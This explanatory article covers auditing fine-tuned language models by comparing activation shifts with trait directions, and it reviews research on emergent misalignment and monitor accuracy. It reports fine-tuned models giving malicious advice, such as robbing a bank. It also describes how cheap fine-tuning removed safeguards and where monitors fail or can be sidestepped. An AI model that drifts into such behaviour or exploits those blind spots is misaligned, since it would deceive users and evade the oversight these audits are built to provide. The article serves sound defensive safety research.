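# Auditing third-party fine-tunes by comparing activation shifts against known trait directions

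## Measuring what a fine-tune changed

Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on a smaller dataset, usually to suit it to one task or house style. Several companies have sold it as a service. For example, an insurance firm uploads customer questions with the answers it wants, and the provider trains a copy of its model to reply in the firm's style. The provider has the training data and the new model, but it does not know what else the training changed. The model may have stopped refusing requests it used to refuse, or it may flatter users more. A website that hosts public models has the same problem when somebody uploads a fine-tuned copy of one, and the host may never see the training data.

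One proposed method compares a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input, before and after tuning. An auditor runs the same inputs through both versions and checks whether the difference points in directions that researchers have already linked to traits such as harmlessness, refusal or deception. If this works, neither version has to generate answers, which saves compute, and the auditor does not have to find the one question that would expose a problem.

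### How a dataset becomes a changed model

OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepts files with as few as 10 examples, according to its guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*. The company recommends starting with 50, and a job takes minutes or hours. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, describes an experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on 10 examples through OpenAI's public service compromised the model's safeguards. The fine-tuning cost less than $0.20.

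OpenAI is now closing that service. New users can no longer join, and a thread on the company's forum, *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, quotes a notice that gives existing customers until January 6, 2027 to run new jobs. Their existing fine-tunes will keep running until OpenAI retires the base models. Auditing will still be needed after the service closes, both for those fine-tunes and because anyone can tune a model whose weights are public.

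Weights are the numbers that training sets, billions of them in a large model, arranged in matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of them, which means that every customer's version is as large as the original. Most of the experiments in this field use a cheaper method, the low-rank adapter or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced. Their method freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and adds to it the product of two thin matrices:

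W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, it holds about 151 million numbers. At rank 4, B is 12,288 × 4 and A is 4 × 12,288, so together they hold about 98,000. Training changes only A and B. B starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly like the original. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, Hu and colleagues cut the file that stores one fine-tune from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. At that size, the original model and a hundred customers' fine-tunes take up about 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

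The arrangement also gives an auditor who has the original model and the adapter access to both versions, because leaving out BA restores the base model. The base model here is the model before the customer's fine-tuning, including any safety training its developer gave it.

The adapter also records which weights changed and by how much, but a change in a weight matrix is hard to interpret until an input passes through it. Auditors therefore look at activations. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector of numbers called its activation. Activations depend on the input as well as the weights, which stay fixed after training, so they show how the changed weights affect the model's processing of a particular text.

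### Why reading the dataset may not be enough

A provider that receives the training file can read it or have another model read it, but a 2025 discovery showed that this can fall short. Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, paired with answers that contained security holes. The tuned model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow harmful task is called emergent misalignment. A careful reviewer of that file would have found the bad code but would have had little reason to predict the malicious answers to other questions.

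Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and extended it to eight more subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. For each subject, they had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions and give each one a correct answer, an obviously wrong answer and a subtly wrong answer. Training on the correct answers did no harm, but training on either kind of wrong answer produced a broadly misaligned model. One model was fine-tuned only on bad advice about cars. When a user asked it for ways to make money quickly, its first suggestions were to rob a bank and start a Ponzi scheme.

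Two of their findings matter for a reviewer trying to catch bad training data. Subtly wrong answers, which are harder to spot, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. Part of that gap may come from the scoring, which excluded absurd or satirical replies as incoherent. Models trained on obvious errors gave more of those replies. Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad answers, and found that subtly wrong health advice caused mild misalignment when it made up a quarter of the data, while insecure code had to make up three quarters.

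*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) compares two training sets built from chemistry questions on a public question-and-answer site, one with the highest-voted answers and one with the lowest-voted. Both sets caused broad misalignment, though the low-voted answers caused more. If good human-written chemistry answers can do this, a reviewer could approve every line of a training file and still release a worse model. One explanation the paper discusses is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier, in this case its safety training. The data would then need no harmful content at all. The result deserves some caution, because Wang and colleagues found broad misalignment from human-written data only where the tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the starting model was already slightly misaligned.

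The effect is also more sensitive to details of the training data than the first reports suggested. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, the safe advice seemed to correct the model within about 40 examples and protect it against the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the protection disappeared and the risky advice misaligned the model again. A reviewer looking for harmful content would not think to check answer length.

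A reviewer who relies on reading the training data can also reject a harmless fine-tune. One dataset, made to cause emergent misalignment, consists of number sequences with sinister associations. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) trained four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on it and found that all four remained benign.

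### The recipe

Nghiem and colleagues also give a complete procedure for comparing activations, which they use in a monitor that tracks seven traits. The first phase builds the trait directions once for each base model, and the second measures a fine-tune against them.

A trait direction is a vector in activation space associated with a trait. To build one for harmlessness, they wrote five system prompts (instructions that precede a conversation) telling the model to be safe and responsible, and five telling it to ignore safety. They paired each with the same 30 questions, such as whether it is ever okay to lie. That gives 150 inputs on each side. For every input they recorded the activation at the last token before the model would start its answer. Write h⁺ for the average of the 150 activations with the trait and h⁻ for the average of the 150 without it. The direction is the difference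 between the two, divided by its own length:

d = (h⁺ − h⁻) / ‖h⁺ − h⁻‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector, so d always has length 1. Both sides use the same questions, so the questions' effects mostly cancel out, and what remains reflects the difference in instructions. Researchers disagree about whether that remainder is the trait itself.

The layer also has to be chosen. One way is to add each candidate direction to the activations while the model is writing and see how far the text moves towards the trait without becoming incoherent. This test led to the choice of layer 14 in Llama 3.1 8B and layer 21 in Gemma 2 9B. Using neighbouring layers instead hardly changed detection for those two models, but made it clearly worse for Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

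For the measuring phase they wrote 115 neutral prompts: 25 technical, 25 ethical, 25 emotional, 25 casual and 15 mildly adversarial, in which a user presses the model to agree. None of them mentions the traits. The auditor then goes through these steps:

1. Run the 115 prompts through the base model, record the activation at the last input token at the chosen layer, and average. Call the result h₀.
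2. Do the same with the fine-tuned model. Call the result h₁.
3. Subtract to get the average activation shift, h₁ − h₀.
4. Take the dot product of the shift with d: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the products. This is the projection, the signed length of the shift along the trait direction.
5. Divide the projection by ‖h₀‖, the length of the base model's average activation.

The last step allows comparison between models. Average activations in the models that Nghiem and colleagues tested differed in length by a factor of about 80, so the same raw projection could be a large shift in one model and a negligible one in another. If there are several trait directions, the auditor repeats steps 4 and 5 for each, and the resulting list of projections is the fine-tune's trait profile.

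Other researchers compute the direction differently. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) averages the activations over the tokens of the model's answer under each instruction. A trait direction computed from responses in this way is called a persona vector. The paper's vectors keep their original length, so an auditor has to divide by that length before reading a dot product as a distance. Zhang and colleagues use only the user's prompt, and compare taking the activation at its last token with averaging over all its tokens. The average includes information from the whole prompt but may dilute the signal, while the last token often carries what matters most for the next word. Audits that make these choices differently can give different numbers for the same fine-tune.

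Step 1 assumes that training a model on one subject also shifts its activations on prompts about others, so that small talk about holidays can reveal the effects of training on medical questions. Zhang and colleagues offer some support for this, at least for the narrow harmful datasets they studied. They measured activation shifts on the prompts used in training and on unrelated evaluation prompts, and found that the two sets of shifts pointed in fairly similar directions.

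### A worked example

Activations in the models that Nghiem and colleagues used have 3,584 or 4,096 entries, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose the base model's average activation is (2, 1, 0), the tuned model's is (2.3, 0.4, 0.5), and the harmlessness direction is (0, 1, 0).

The shift is (0.3, −0.6, 0.5). Its dot product with the harmlessness direction is 0.3 × 0 + (−0.6) × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = −0.6. The minus sign means the model moved away from the harmless end. The base average has length √(4 + 1 + 0), or about 2.24, so the normalised projection is −0.6 / 2.24, or about −0.27. In a model whose activations were 80 times as long, the same raw projection of −0.6 would normalise to about −0.003.

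The squared length of the whole shift is 0.09 + 0.36 + 0.25 = 0.70. The part along the harmlessness direction accounts for 0.36 of that, or about 51%. This check does not measure the remaining 49%, so fine-tunes with shifts of (0, −0.6, 0) and (9, −0.6, −9) would get the same reading.

Using more trait directions recovers some of the loss. Suppose we add a second direction, (0.6, −0.8, 0), which also has length 1. The projection onto it is 0.18 + 0.48 = 0.66, so the raw trait profile is (−0.6, 0.66). The two directions overlap heavily, so much of the second number repeats the first rather than showing a separate problem. Together they cover the first two entries of the vector, which account for 64% of the squared shift, but neither would detect a change in the third entry, however large.

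In a real model the uncovered space is far bigger, since seven directions span at most 7 of about 4,000 dimensions. A shift in a random direction would have, on average, less than 0.2% of its squared length within that span. A profile that captured a few per cent would therefore be well above chance but would still leave most of the change unexamined.

### Scoring the check

To turn a projection into a decision, the auditor sets a threshold and flags every fine-tune beyond it. The false positive rate is the share of harmless fine-tunes flagged, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful ones missed. For example, an auditor might score five fine-tunes by how far each fell along the harmlessness direction. The two harmful ones score 0.27 and 0.10, and the three harmless ones score 0.15, 0.05 and 0.02. A threshold of 0.12 flags the models at 0.27 and 0.15, so the false negative rate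 is 1/2 and the false positive rate is 1/3. Lowering the threshold to 0.08 catches both harmful models without adding a false positive. Raising it to 0.20 removes the false positive but misses the harmful model at 0.10.

A third measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful model scores above a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect measure would give 1. The five fine-tunes make six pairs of one harmful and one harmless model. The harmful model scores higher in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

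A high AUROC shows that the scores rank the fine-tunes well, but not that a given threshold will work on the next batch. If the same five fine-tunes came from a different base model and every score were half as large, the AUROC would still be 0.83, but the 0.08 threshold that caught both harmful models would miss one.

All three measures also require someone to decide which fine-tunes are harmful, and research groups decide this differently. Nghiem and colleagues put the questions devised by Betley's group to each saved version of a model, had GPT-4o grade the answers from 0 to 100 for alignment, and called the version dangerous if more than 6% of the usable answers scored below 30. Wang and colleagues used 44 prompts and a stricter grader, which counted malice and the promotion of illegal or unethical acts but not a mere wish for more power. Rao and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each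 of eight harmless questions. They also tried StrongREJECT, a standard test of whether a model complies with harmful requests, and saw no strong sign of misalignment there. Their explanation is that emergent misalignment mostly affects how a model answers innocent questions. A fine-tune can therefore count as harmful on one test and harmless on another, and a published error rate holds only for the test used to decide which fine-tunes were harmful.

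### What an auditor may want to know

It helps to keep apart three questions that a single number can easily blur.

The length of the shift measures how much the fine-tune changed the model's activations. In the worked example it is √0.70, about 0.84, or 37% of the base length. Almost any fine-tune will produce a shift, because the customer wanted a change. A model that has learned to answer in Portuguese may show a large shift without having become any worse.

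*Did a named trait change?* The projection answers this, provided that the direction measures the trait.

The projection of an activation shift onto a trait direction cannot show on its own whether a fine-tune made the model harmful. The auditor also needs a behavioural standard, and evidence from earlier fine-tunes with known outcomes that models with projections of a certain size tend to fail it. Even then, the model could have become harmful in a way unrelated to the traits on the list.

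Researchers disagree about how much comparing activations can help an auditor decide whether a fine-tune is safe to release. Some think known trait directions are good enough for a first screen, and Nghiem and colleagues propose them as a way to decide which models need a full behavioural test that takes little compute itself. Others think the auditor should examine the change without a list of traits. The method of Wang and colleagues, for instance, uses a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as a few active features out of many) to find which features grew most during tuning. A third group thinks auditors can judge safety only from the training data and the tuned model's behaviour. Microsoft describes checking both in its Azure fine-tuning service before a customer can deploy a model.

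## The case for screening with known trait directions

The first argument for known directions is that they take less computation than testing behaviour. To check one saved version of a model for emergent misalignment, Nghiem and colleagues asked it 72 open-ended questions, let it write up to 600 tokens on each, and called GPT-4o twice per answer to grade alignment and coherence separately. A provider with thousands of customers would have to repeat that for every fine-tune. Measuring a trait profile takes one reading of each of the 115 neutral prompts, seven dot products and one call to a small statistical model.

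Fixing the directions before any fine-tuning also makes the results easier to use. Each number in the profile corresponds to a named trait, so a reviewer who sees a large fall in harmlessness has some idea where to begin a fuller test. Because the provider measures every fine-tune of a base model against the same seven directions, it can compare customers' fine-tunes and learn from past cases what a dangerous profile looks like. It could not do this if it derived the directions separately from each fine-tune.

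Screening depends on the profile tracking how the model behaves, and Nghiem and colleagues' monitor is the most thorough test of that so far.

### From seven numbers to an alarm

The monitor's seven traits are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (accepting correction from humans), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and confidence. The researchers built every direction the same way as the one for harmlessness. When they compared candidate layers, they had GPT-5-mini judge the altered answers blind and required at least 90% of answers to stay coherent at every layer.

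An auditor still needs a rule for turning a profile into a decision, and the researchers derived theirs from fine-tunes with known outcomes. They trained low-rank adapters for four open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B) on four calibration datasets: code with deliberate security holes, bad medical advice, a mostly harmless mixture that included some harmful requests with answers, and maths problems as a harmless control. They ran each dataset with three random seeds, using 1,000 examples per run, and saved 13 checkpoints (copies of the model at different points in training) from each run. This gave 12 runs and 156 checkpoints for each base model.

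They had a trait profile and a measured misalignment rate for every checkpoint, so they could fit a regressor, a statistical model that predicts one number from others. Their main version is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. It predicts the misalignment rate from the seven numbers in the trait profile, and the monitor flags the checkpoint if the prediction exceeds 6%.

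The same 6% line determines which checkpoints count as truly dangerous. The researchers chose it on the calibration data, above the 1.4% they treat as noise in an untouched model and below the roughly 8% at which misalignment becomes obvious. If all 72 answers are usable, a checkpoint needs at least five bad ones to cross the line, so a single answer can decide its label. No monitor could be expected to match such labels perfectly.

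### One dominant axis

Before testing the alarm, Nghiem and colleagues used principal component analysis to find the axis along which the profiles of the 48 finished calibration runs varied most. This axis accounted for 78.6% of the variance. Harmlessness and helpfulness have the largest weights on it (0.60 and 0.52), while power-seeking and confidence have negative weights (about −0.31 each). Fine-tuning tended to move the models along this axis towards less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking.

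The leading axis holds 78.6% of the variation. If seven independent traits varied equally, each axis would hold about 14%, but the trait directions overlap, and overlap alone produces a dominant axis. For a fairer baseline, the researchers replaced every shift with a random one of the same length. Across 1,000 such draws, the leading axis held 54.5% at the 95th percentile. The real figure is about 24 points higher, which is good evidence that fine-tunes on different subjects move models in a shared direction, though the gap is much smaller than the one from 14%.

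The axis is also stable. Leaving out any one calibration dataset hardly rotated it, and adding the three test datasets raised its share of the variance slightly, to 80.8%.

For Llama and Gemma, however, training on the maths problems moved the model in almost the same direction as training on the bad medical advice, only less far. Distance along the axis separates many harmful runs from harmless ones, but it is not enough on its own. Two Llama runs, one trained on insecure code and the other on subtle misinformation, ended up at almost the same distance, but the first gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the second 29.2%. Their full seven-number profiles differed, which is the reason for keeping all seven numbers.

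### Accuracy on new datasets

The test used three datasets that were not used for calibration: the number sequences with sinister associations, risky financial advice, and subtly wrong professional advice on medicine, law and security. Fine-tuning four models on each dataset with three seeds produced 36 runs and 468 checkpoints, of which 217 were dangerous.

The monitor missed 4 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and flagged 5 of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its AUROC was 0.989. Checkpoints from the same run resemble each other, so the researchers calculated their uncertainty by resampling whole runs. The 95% intervals are still fairly narrow, at 0.4% to 3.6% for the false negative rate and 0.4% to 4.4% for the false positive rate.

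The result does not seem to depend on which model graded the answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash regraded the same answers from the 36 finished models and put every model on the same side of the 6% threshold as GPT-4o had. The researchers also wrote a separate safety test of 140 prompts, with different questions and a different grading scale, and the monitor's decisions matched its results for 96.4% of checkpoints.

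The 468 checkpoints are less varied than they may appear. All 12 runs that stayed safe throughout were trained on the number sequences, and they supply 156 of the 251 safe checkpoints. The other 95 are early checkpoints from runs that later became dangerous. Ordinary customer data is a harder test, although the monitor also did well on a set of harmless runs matched to harmful ones.

The choice of regressor also matters. Gradient boosting, another method built from decision trees, missed 2.3% of dangerous checkpoints on the new datasets but raised 29 false alarms, compared with 5 for the random forest. The calibration data gave no clear reason to prefer the random forest. When the researchers calibrated on three of the four datasets and tested on the fourth, the two methods were about equally accurate, and gradient boosting had the higher AUROC (0.916 against 0.889). A provider following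 the same procedure could reasonably have chosen gradient boosting, with its false positive rate of 11.6%.

That exercise also showed how much the monitor depends on its examples. When bad medical advice was the omitted dataset, the monitor missed 85% of the dangerous medical checkpoints for Llama and all of them for Qwen and Gemma. Two of the three test datasets consist of harmful advice, so the good headline result might have come from having other harmful advice among the monitor's examples.

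Nghiem and colleagues checked this by regrouping their data. They removed all harmful advice from the calibration data, added the number sequences and a dataset of reckless extreme-sports stories, and tested the monitor on the advice. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the sports stories, it missed 68.0%. Without those stories, the calibration data for Qwen and Gemma contained no dangerous checkpoints, and Llama's contained three. Mistral's still contained 65, and its monitor missed only 1.9%. Calibration seems to need plenty of dangerous checkpoints, though these can come from fine-tunes on a different subject.

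### When the alarm sounds

Of the 36 test runs, 24 became dangerous. In four of them, the alarm came before the misalignment rate crossed 6%, in 16 it came at the same checkpoint, and in four it came afterwards. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart, so the alarm detects misalignment at about the time it emerges and gives little advance warning.

Detecting misalignment when it first appears may be good enough for a provider that keeps earlier checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained models from four families to write insecure code. On average, 93% of the learning on that task happened before broad misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases where misalignment appeared, stopping training earlier avoided it while keeping at least 90% of the task performance. A provider could therefore go back one or two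 checkpoints and still deliver most of the performance the customer wanted. This assumes that models also learn most of a harmless task before misalignment appears, since the task in that experiment was itself harmful. A website that receives only the finished model has no earlier checkpoint to go back to.

### How other measurements compare

A provider might not need trait directions if a simpler input worked as well. Nghiem and colleagues tested several other inputs with the same kinds of regressor on the same 468 checkpoints. For each input, the table shows the regressor that missed the fewest dangerous checkpoints, except for the persona vector, whose regressor they had chosen on calibration data.

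| Input to the regressor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait directions | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Single persona vector for "evil" | 3.7% | 25.5% | 0.939 |
| Size of the adapter's weight change, layer by layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Seven main directions of the calibration shifts | 18.0% | 2.0% | 0.957 |
| Distance along the dominant trait axis | 18.9% | 4.8% | 0.939 |
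| Seven directions fitted to the misalignment rates | 19.8% | 2.0% | 0.960 |
| Length of the whole activation shift | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 31.8% | 19.9% | 0.873 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |
| Size of the adapter's weight change, overall | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |

Providers already record training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training answers. It was close to useless here because a model can learn good and bad advice equally well. The length of the activation shift, which requires no trait directions, did much better but still missed almost a quarter of the dangerous checkpoints. The sparse autoencoder was small, with 256 features and a few seconds of training, so its score is little evidence of what larger ones can do.

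The persona vector is the most interesting alternative to the seven traits because it is also a known direction fixed in advance. It comes from 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful answers that each base model wrote. Projecting onto this vector missed 8 of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (3.7%) and raised 64 false alarms. With a random forest, the false alarm rate fell to 8.4%, but the miss rate rose to 14.7%. No version of the persona vector came close to the seven traits on both misses and false alarms.

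Seven directions beat one in the paper's experiment, but that result is stronger evidence for the complete procedure than for using more directions. With ridge regression, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs, the seven traits missed 16.6%, flagged 21.1% of safe checkpoints and had an AUROC of 0.936, no better than the persona vector's 0.939. With a random forest, honesty alone missed only 2.8%. The persona vector's reading may also have been noisier, because it was averaged over 20 prompts instead of 115.

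What the directions represent seems to matter. The researchers built seven more directions in a similar way for verbosity, formality, technicality, humour, concreteness, warmth and creativity, none of which is closely related to safety. A random forest using these missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, and one using seven random directions missed 43.9%.

Three traits can be enough for a provider that wants a shorter list. Screening with honesty, harmlessness and corrigibility led to the same decisions as screening with all seven traits. But screening with harmlessness, helpfulness and power-seeking, which had looked like the safest trio on the calibration data, missed 63 dangerous checkpoints, including every one of Llama's. The most informative traits vary from model to model, so keeping all seven is a sensible precaution when each extra one requires only a single dot product. This variation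 also weakens the claim that the profile is easy to interpret. Nghiem and colleagues themselves advise treating the seven numbers as joint coordinates rather than separate readings of character.

### When the setup changes

Those figures apply to the base models, training method and run length used in calibration. The researchers changed each in turn.

The researchers applied the regressors fitted on the four smaller models to two 14-billion-parameter models, without using calibration data from either. On Microsoft's Phi-4, the random forest caught every dangerous checkpoint and flagged 7.4% of the safe ones. On Qwen 2.5 14B, it missed all 55 dangerous checkpoints, even though the calibration set included a smaller model from the same family. Ridge regression missed 34.5% of them, and a new random forest fitted on Qwen 14B's own calibration runs missed 16.4%. Calibrating on a model from the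 same family evidently did not ensure that the monitor would transfer, so a provider would be unwise to skip calibration for a new base model.

Monitors calibrated on adapters still ranked fully fine-tuned models well. The random forest reached an AUROC of 0.93 and raised no false alarms, but it missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints. Full fine-tuning completes most of its movement along the dominant axis within 10 steps, compared with about 60 for adapters, and the regressor consistently underestimated misalignment. Flagging predictions above 3.5% instead of 6% would have cut the misses to 8.9%. The researchers chose that threshold using the known results for these checkpoints, so a provider would need some fully fine-tuned examples of its own to set it.

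In longer runs of 5,000 examples and 626 steps, even harmless training can shift a model's activations a long way. For these runs, the researchers built a different alarm that replaced the seven trait measurements with the distance along the dominant axis, the number of steps so far, and the ratio of the two. They also added a long harmless run to the calibration data. This alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint on all four models, with few false alarms. Versions that kept the seven traits were less reliable.

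When the base model was already misaligned, the monitor failed completely, never raising an alarm at any threshold. A plausible reason is that an activation shift measures change, and a model that starts out misaligned needs to change less to end up misaligned. Recalibration did not solve the problem. At thresholds up to 15%, the recalibrated monitor flagged everything. The best compromise was at around 22%, where it missed 21% of checkpoints above that rate and flagged 10% of those below. An auditor who receives a fine-tune of a fine-tune would therefore want to compare it with the developer's original model, if they can find out which one it was.

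When GPT-4.1 paraphrased all 70 instructions used to build the directions, keeping their meaning, the AUROC barely moved, from 0.989 to 0.984, but the share of dangerous checkpoints missed rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Full fine-tuning produced much the same pattern. The scores still ranked the models in roughly the right order, but the old threshold was no longer in the right place.

The burden of calibration depends on how often the setup changes. Calibrating one base model took 12 training runs and more than 11,000 graded answers (72 questions for each of 156 checkpoints). A provider that offers a few base models and a fixed training recipe only has to do this once per base model and can reuse the results for every later customer, but a host that accepts models tuned in any way might have to repeat it constantly.

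### Why directions from the base model might work

Trait directions extracted from a model before fine-tuning may not capture the changes that fine-tuning makes. Fine-tuning could produce bad behaviour through a new internal mechanism that the base model never used, and activations might then show no shift along the known directions.

One reason to screen with known trait directions is that the model may already contain the character it turns into. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026), a philosophical paper about which parts of a language model could count as a mind, describes models as adopting a persona to suit the context. On this account, some directions in activation space organise the available personas, and training on insecure code pushes the model along them towards an evil one.

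*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this idea directly on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model first wrote answers under a neutral instruction. It then read each answer twice, once after an instruction describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after an instruction describing the writer as carefully cautious. Because the answer's text was identical both times, the difference in activations came from what the model had been told about the writer.

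Nadaf repeated this for medicine, finance, sports and code, and for each subject kept the four directions that best captured the difference. Each set of four directions spans a subspace, which contains every combination of them. The four subspaces overlapped 657 times as much as random subspaces of the same size would. The model apparently represents a reckless doctor and a reckless programmer in related ways, even before anyone trains it to act like either.

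The main experiment used a version of this subspace at three layers, which Nadaf saved before running any of the fine-tunes. During fine-tuning on risky financial advice, Nadaf subtracted the part of the activations inside the subspace, so the model had to learn without it. Nadaf stopped the subtraction before the behavioural test. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7% of answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The rate was 0.0% when the persona subspace was removed during fine-tuning, and 27.5% when a random subspace of the same size was removed instead.

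Nadaf also tested the reverse by adding the persona direction to the activations of the original model, which had received no harmful training. Misalignment rose with the size of the added vector, reaching 45.4% when the vector was 30% of the typical activation length. A random vector of the same length had no effect.

Another of Nadaf's measurements may matter even more for auditing. Three misaligned models published by other researchers, trained separately on medical, financial and sports data, had shifted in nearly the same direction. Their similarity was 0.90, compared with 0.11 for matched random adapters. If harmful fine-tunes on different subjects regularly move a model the same way, auditors can use one set of directions for many customers.

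These results call for caution, partly because they all come from one model and from low-rank adapters. The intervention also eliminated the behaviour that the training was supposed to teach, reducing the rate of reckless financial advice from 90% to zero. Nadaf measured that behaviour and the broad misalignment with the same alignment grades, so a general improvement in alignment would lower both. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish between removing something specific to misalignment and removing the model's ability to take on any bad character. The random subspace matched the persona subspace in size, but probably not in how heavily the model uses it. Removing any heavily used subspace might have had some effect, and Nadaf did not run that control.

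Removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned had a weaker effect, reducing misalignment from 27.9% to 17.7%. These directions may not capture all of the finished model's misalignment, or intervening after training may just be less effective. The first possibility would be a problem for auditors, who usually see the model after training.

Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, provide some evidence from other model sizes. They found a persona direction in Qwen2.5-32B that affects misalignment, and they report that an auditor can screen for it in the settings they tested. Training an adapter on insecure code shifted activations along this direction and made 3.4% of answers misaligned. Full fine-tuning on the same data made only 0.3% misaligned, and in the instruction-tuned version of the model it shifted activations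 the opposite way. The shift along the persona direction therefore matched the outcome in both cases, whereas a reviewer looking only at the dataset would have expected misalignment from full fine-tuning too.

They also found that steering a model away from the direction during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice increased misalignment, from about 19% to 28% in the 32-billion-parameter model and from 24% to 50% in a 7-billion-parameter one. Steering in random directions did not increase it. If a customer's training procedure has pushed against the direction an auditor measures, a reassuring projection may be weaker evidence of safety than usual.

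### Whether neutral prompts pick up the change

Even if harmful training moves a model along existing directions, the monitor has to detect this on prompts unrelated to the training data. Zhang and colleagues measured how similar the shifts on unrelated prompts are to those on the training prompts. They extracted the main directions of variation from the training-prompt shifts and tried to rebuild the shift on each unrelated prompt from those directions alone. With 128 directions, and using the last token of the prompt, the rebuilt shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 to 0.9 with the real ones, where 1 means identical direction. The match was better at layer 32 than at layer 64, the model's last.

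They also tried a simpler method, adding the average shift from the training prompts to the original model's activations on unrelated prompts. At layer 32 this brought the activations closer to those of the fine-tuned model, so part of the change seems to carry over from one subject to another.

How much carries over depends on the prompt. At layer 32, Zhang and colleagues could rebuild an unrelated prompt's shift better when its activations before tuning overlapped more with those of the training prompts. This overlap explained about 84% of the variation between prompts, compared with 3% when they replaced the training prompts' directions with random ones. Some of the monitor's 115 prompts will therefore probably show a given fine-tune more clearly than others, which is a reason to cover a wide range of topics, as Nghiem and colleagues did.

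The monitor uses seven directions, far fewer than the 128, and the match was weaker with fewer directions. But the monitor only has to capture enough of the shift to tell harmful fine-tunes from harmless ones. Zhang and colleagues' results don't show whether it would, because their activation comparisons covered adapters trained on risky financial advice or insecure code, on two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. They did not include adapters trained on harmless data, and the effects of that training may spread to unrelated prompts in much the same way.

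## The case for reading the change without a trait list

A check with seven trait directions can only detect changes that show up along those seven. Researchers have trained one model to love cats, and another to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models (programs that score a model's answers during training) prefer, such as a belief that recipes score higher if they contain chocolate. No provider would think to put that belief on a trait list. An auditor can instead start from the difference between the original and fine-tuned models and work out what it contains.

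In Nghiem and colleagues' comparison, inputs without named traits did worse than the seven directions, but that experiment was about emergent misalignment, which the researchers already knew about. The case for doing without a list depends on finding problems that nobody has named yet, so in a fairer test, the investigator wouldn't know what the fine-tune was for.

### The Activation Difference Lens

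Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, uses 10,000 passages of ordinary web text unrelated to the fine-tuning. They run the start of each passage through both models, record the activations at the middle layer, and average the activation shift across passages for each of the first five tokens. This produces five vectors, which the auditor must then interpret.

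One way to read activation shifts without a trait list is to translate them into words. The researchers write a prompt that repeats each word and ends with a placeholder. They then replace the activation at the placeholder with a scaled copy of the shift, and the model continues the pattern with the words that the shift most resembles. For a model trained on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "options" and "investments". Across the test models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the training data at the best of the five positions.

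The other way is to amplify the shift by adding a multiple of it to the fine-tuned model's activations at every token as the model writes. The researchers use the largest multiple that keeps the text coherent. When they asked the financial model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it recommended high-growth stocks instead. In general, the amplified text resembled the fine-tuning data, which the researchers had treated as unknown.

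Minder and colleagues tested whether these clues help an investigator by giving them to GPT-5 and asking it to work out what each fine-tune was for. GPT-5 could also send up to five prompts to both models. For comparison, other copies of GPT-5 saw only the models' ordinary answers and could send up to 50 prompts. Another model graded every explanation from 1 to 5 on how well it matched the fine-tune's actual purpose.

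The 33 test models were built from seven base models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had learned harmful advice, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one had learned a preference for cats from number sequences. With the lens, GPT-5 identified the broad objective (a grade of at least 2) for 91% of them. The best investigator without internal data did so for 39%, with ten times as many prompts. GPT-5 reached 82% when it used only the lens and asked the models nothing.

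The 91% overstates success at safety auditing. A fine-tune on bad medical advice earned a grade of 2 if the investigator recognised either that the subject was medicine or that the advice was bad, and a provider whose customer runs a clinic already knows the subject. The lens alone reliably revealed misaligned training data or odd behaviour in only three of the six harmful-advice models.

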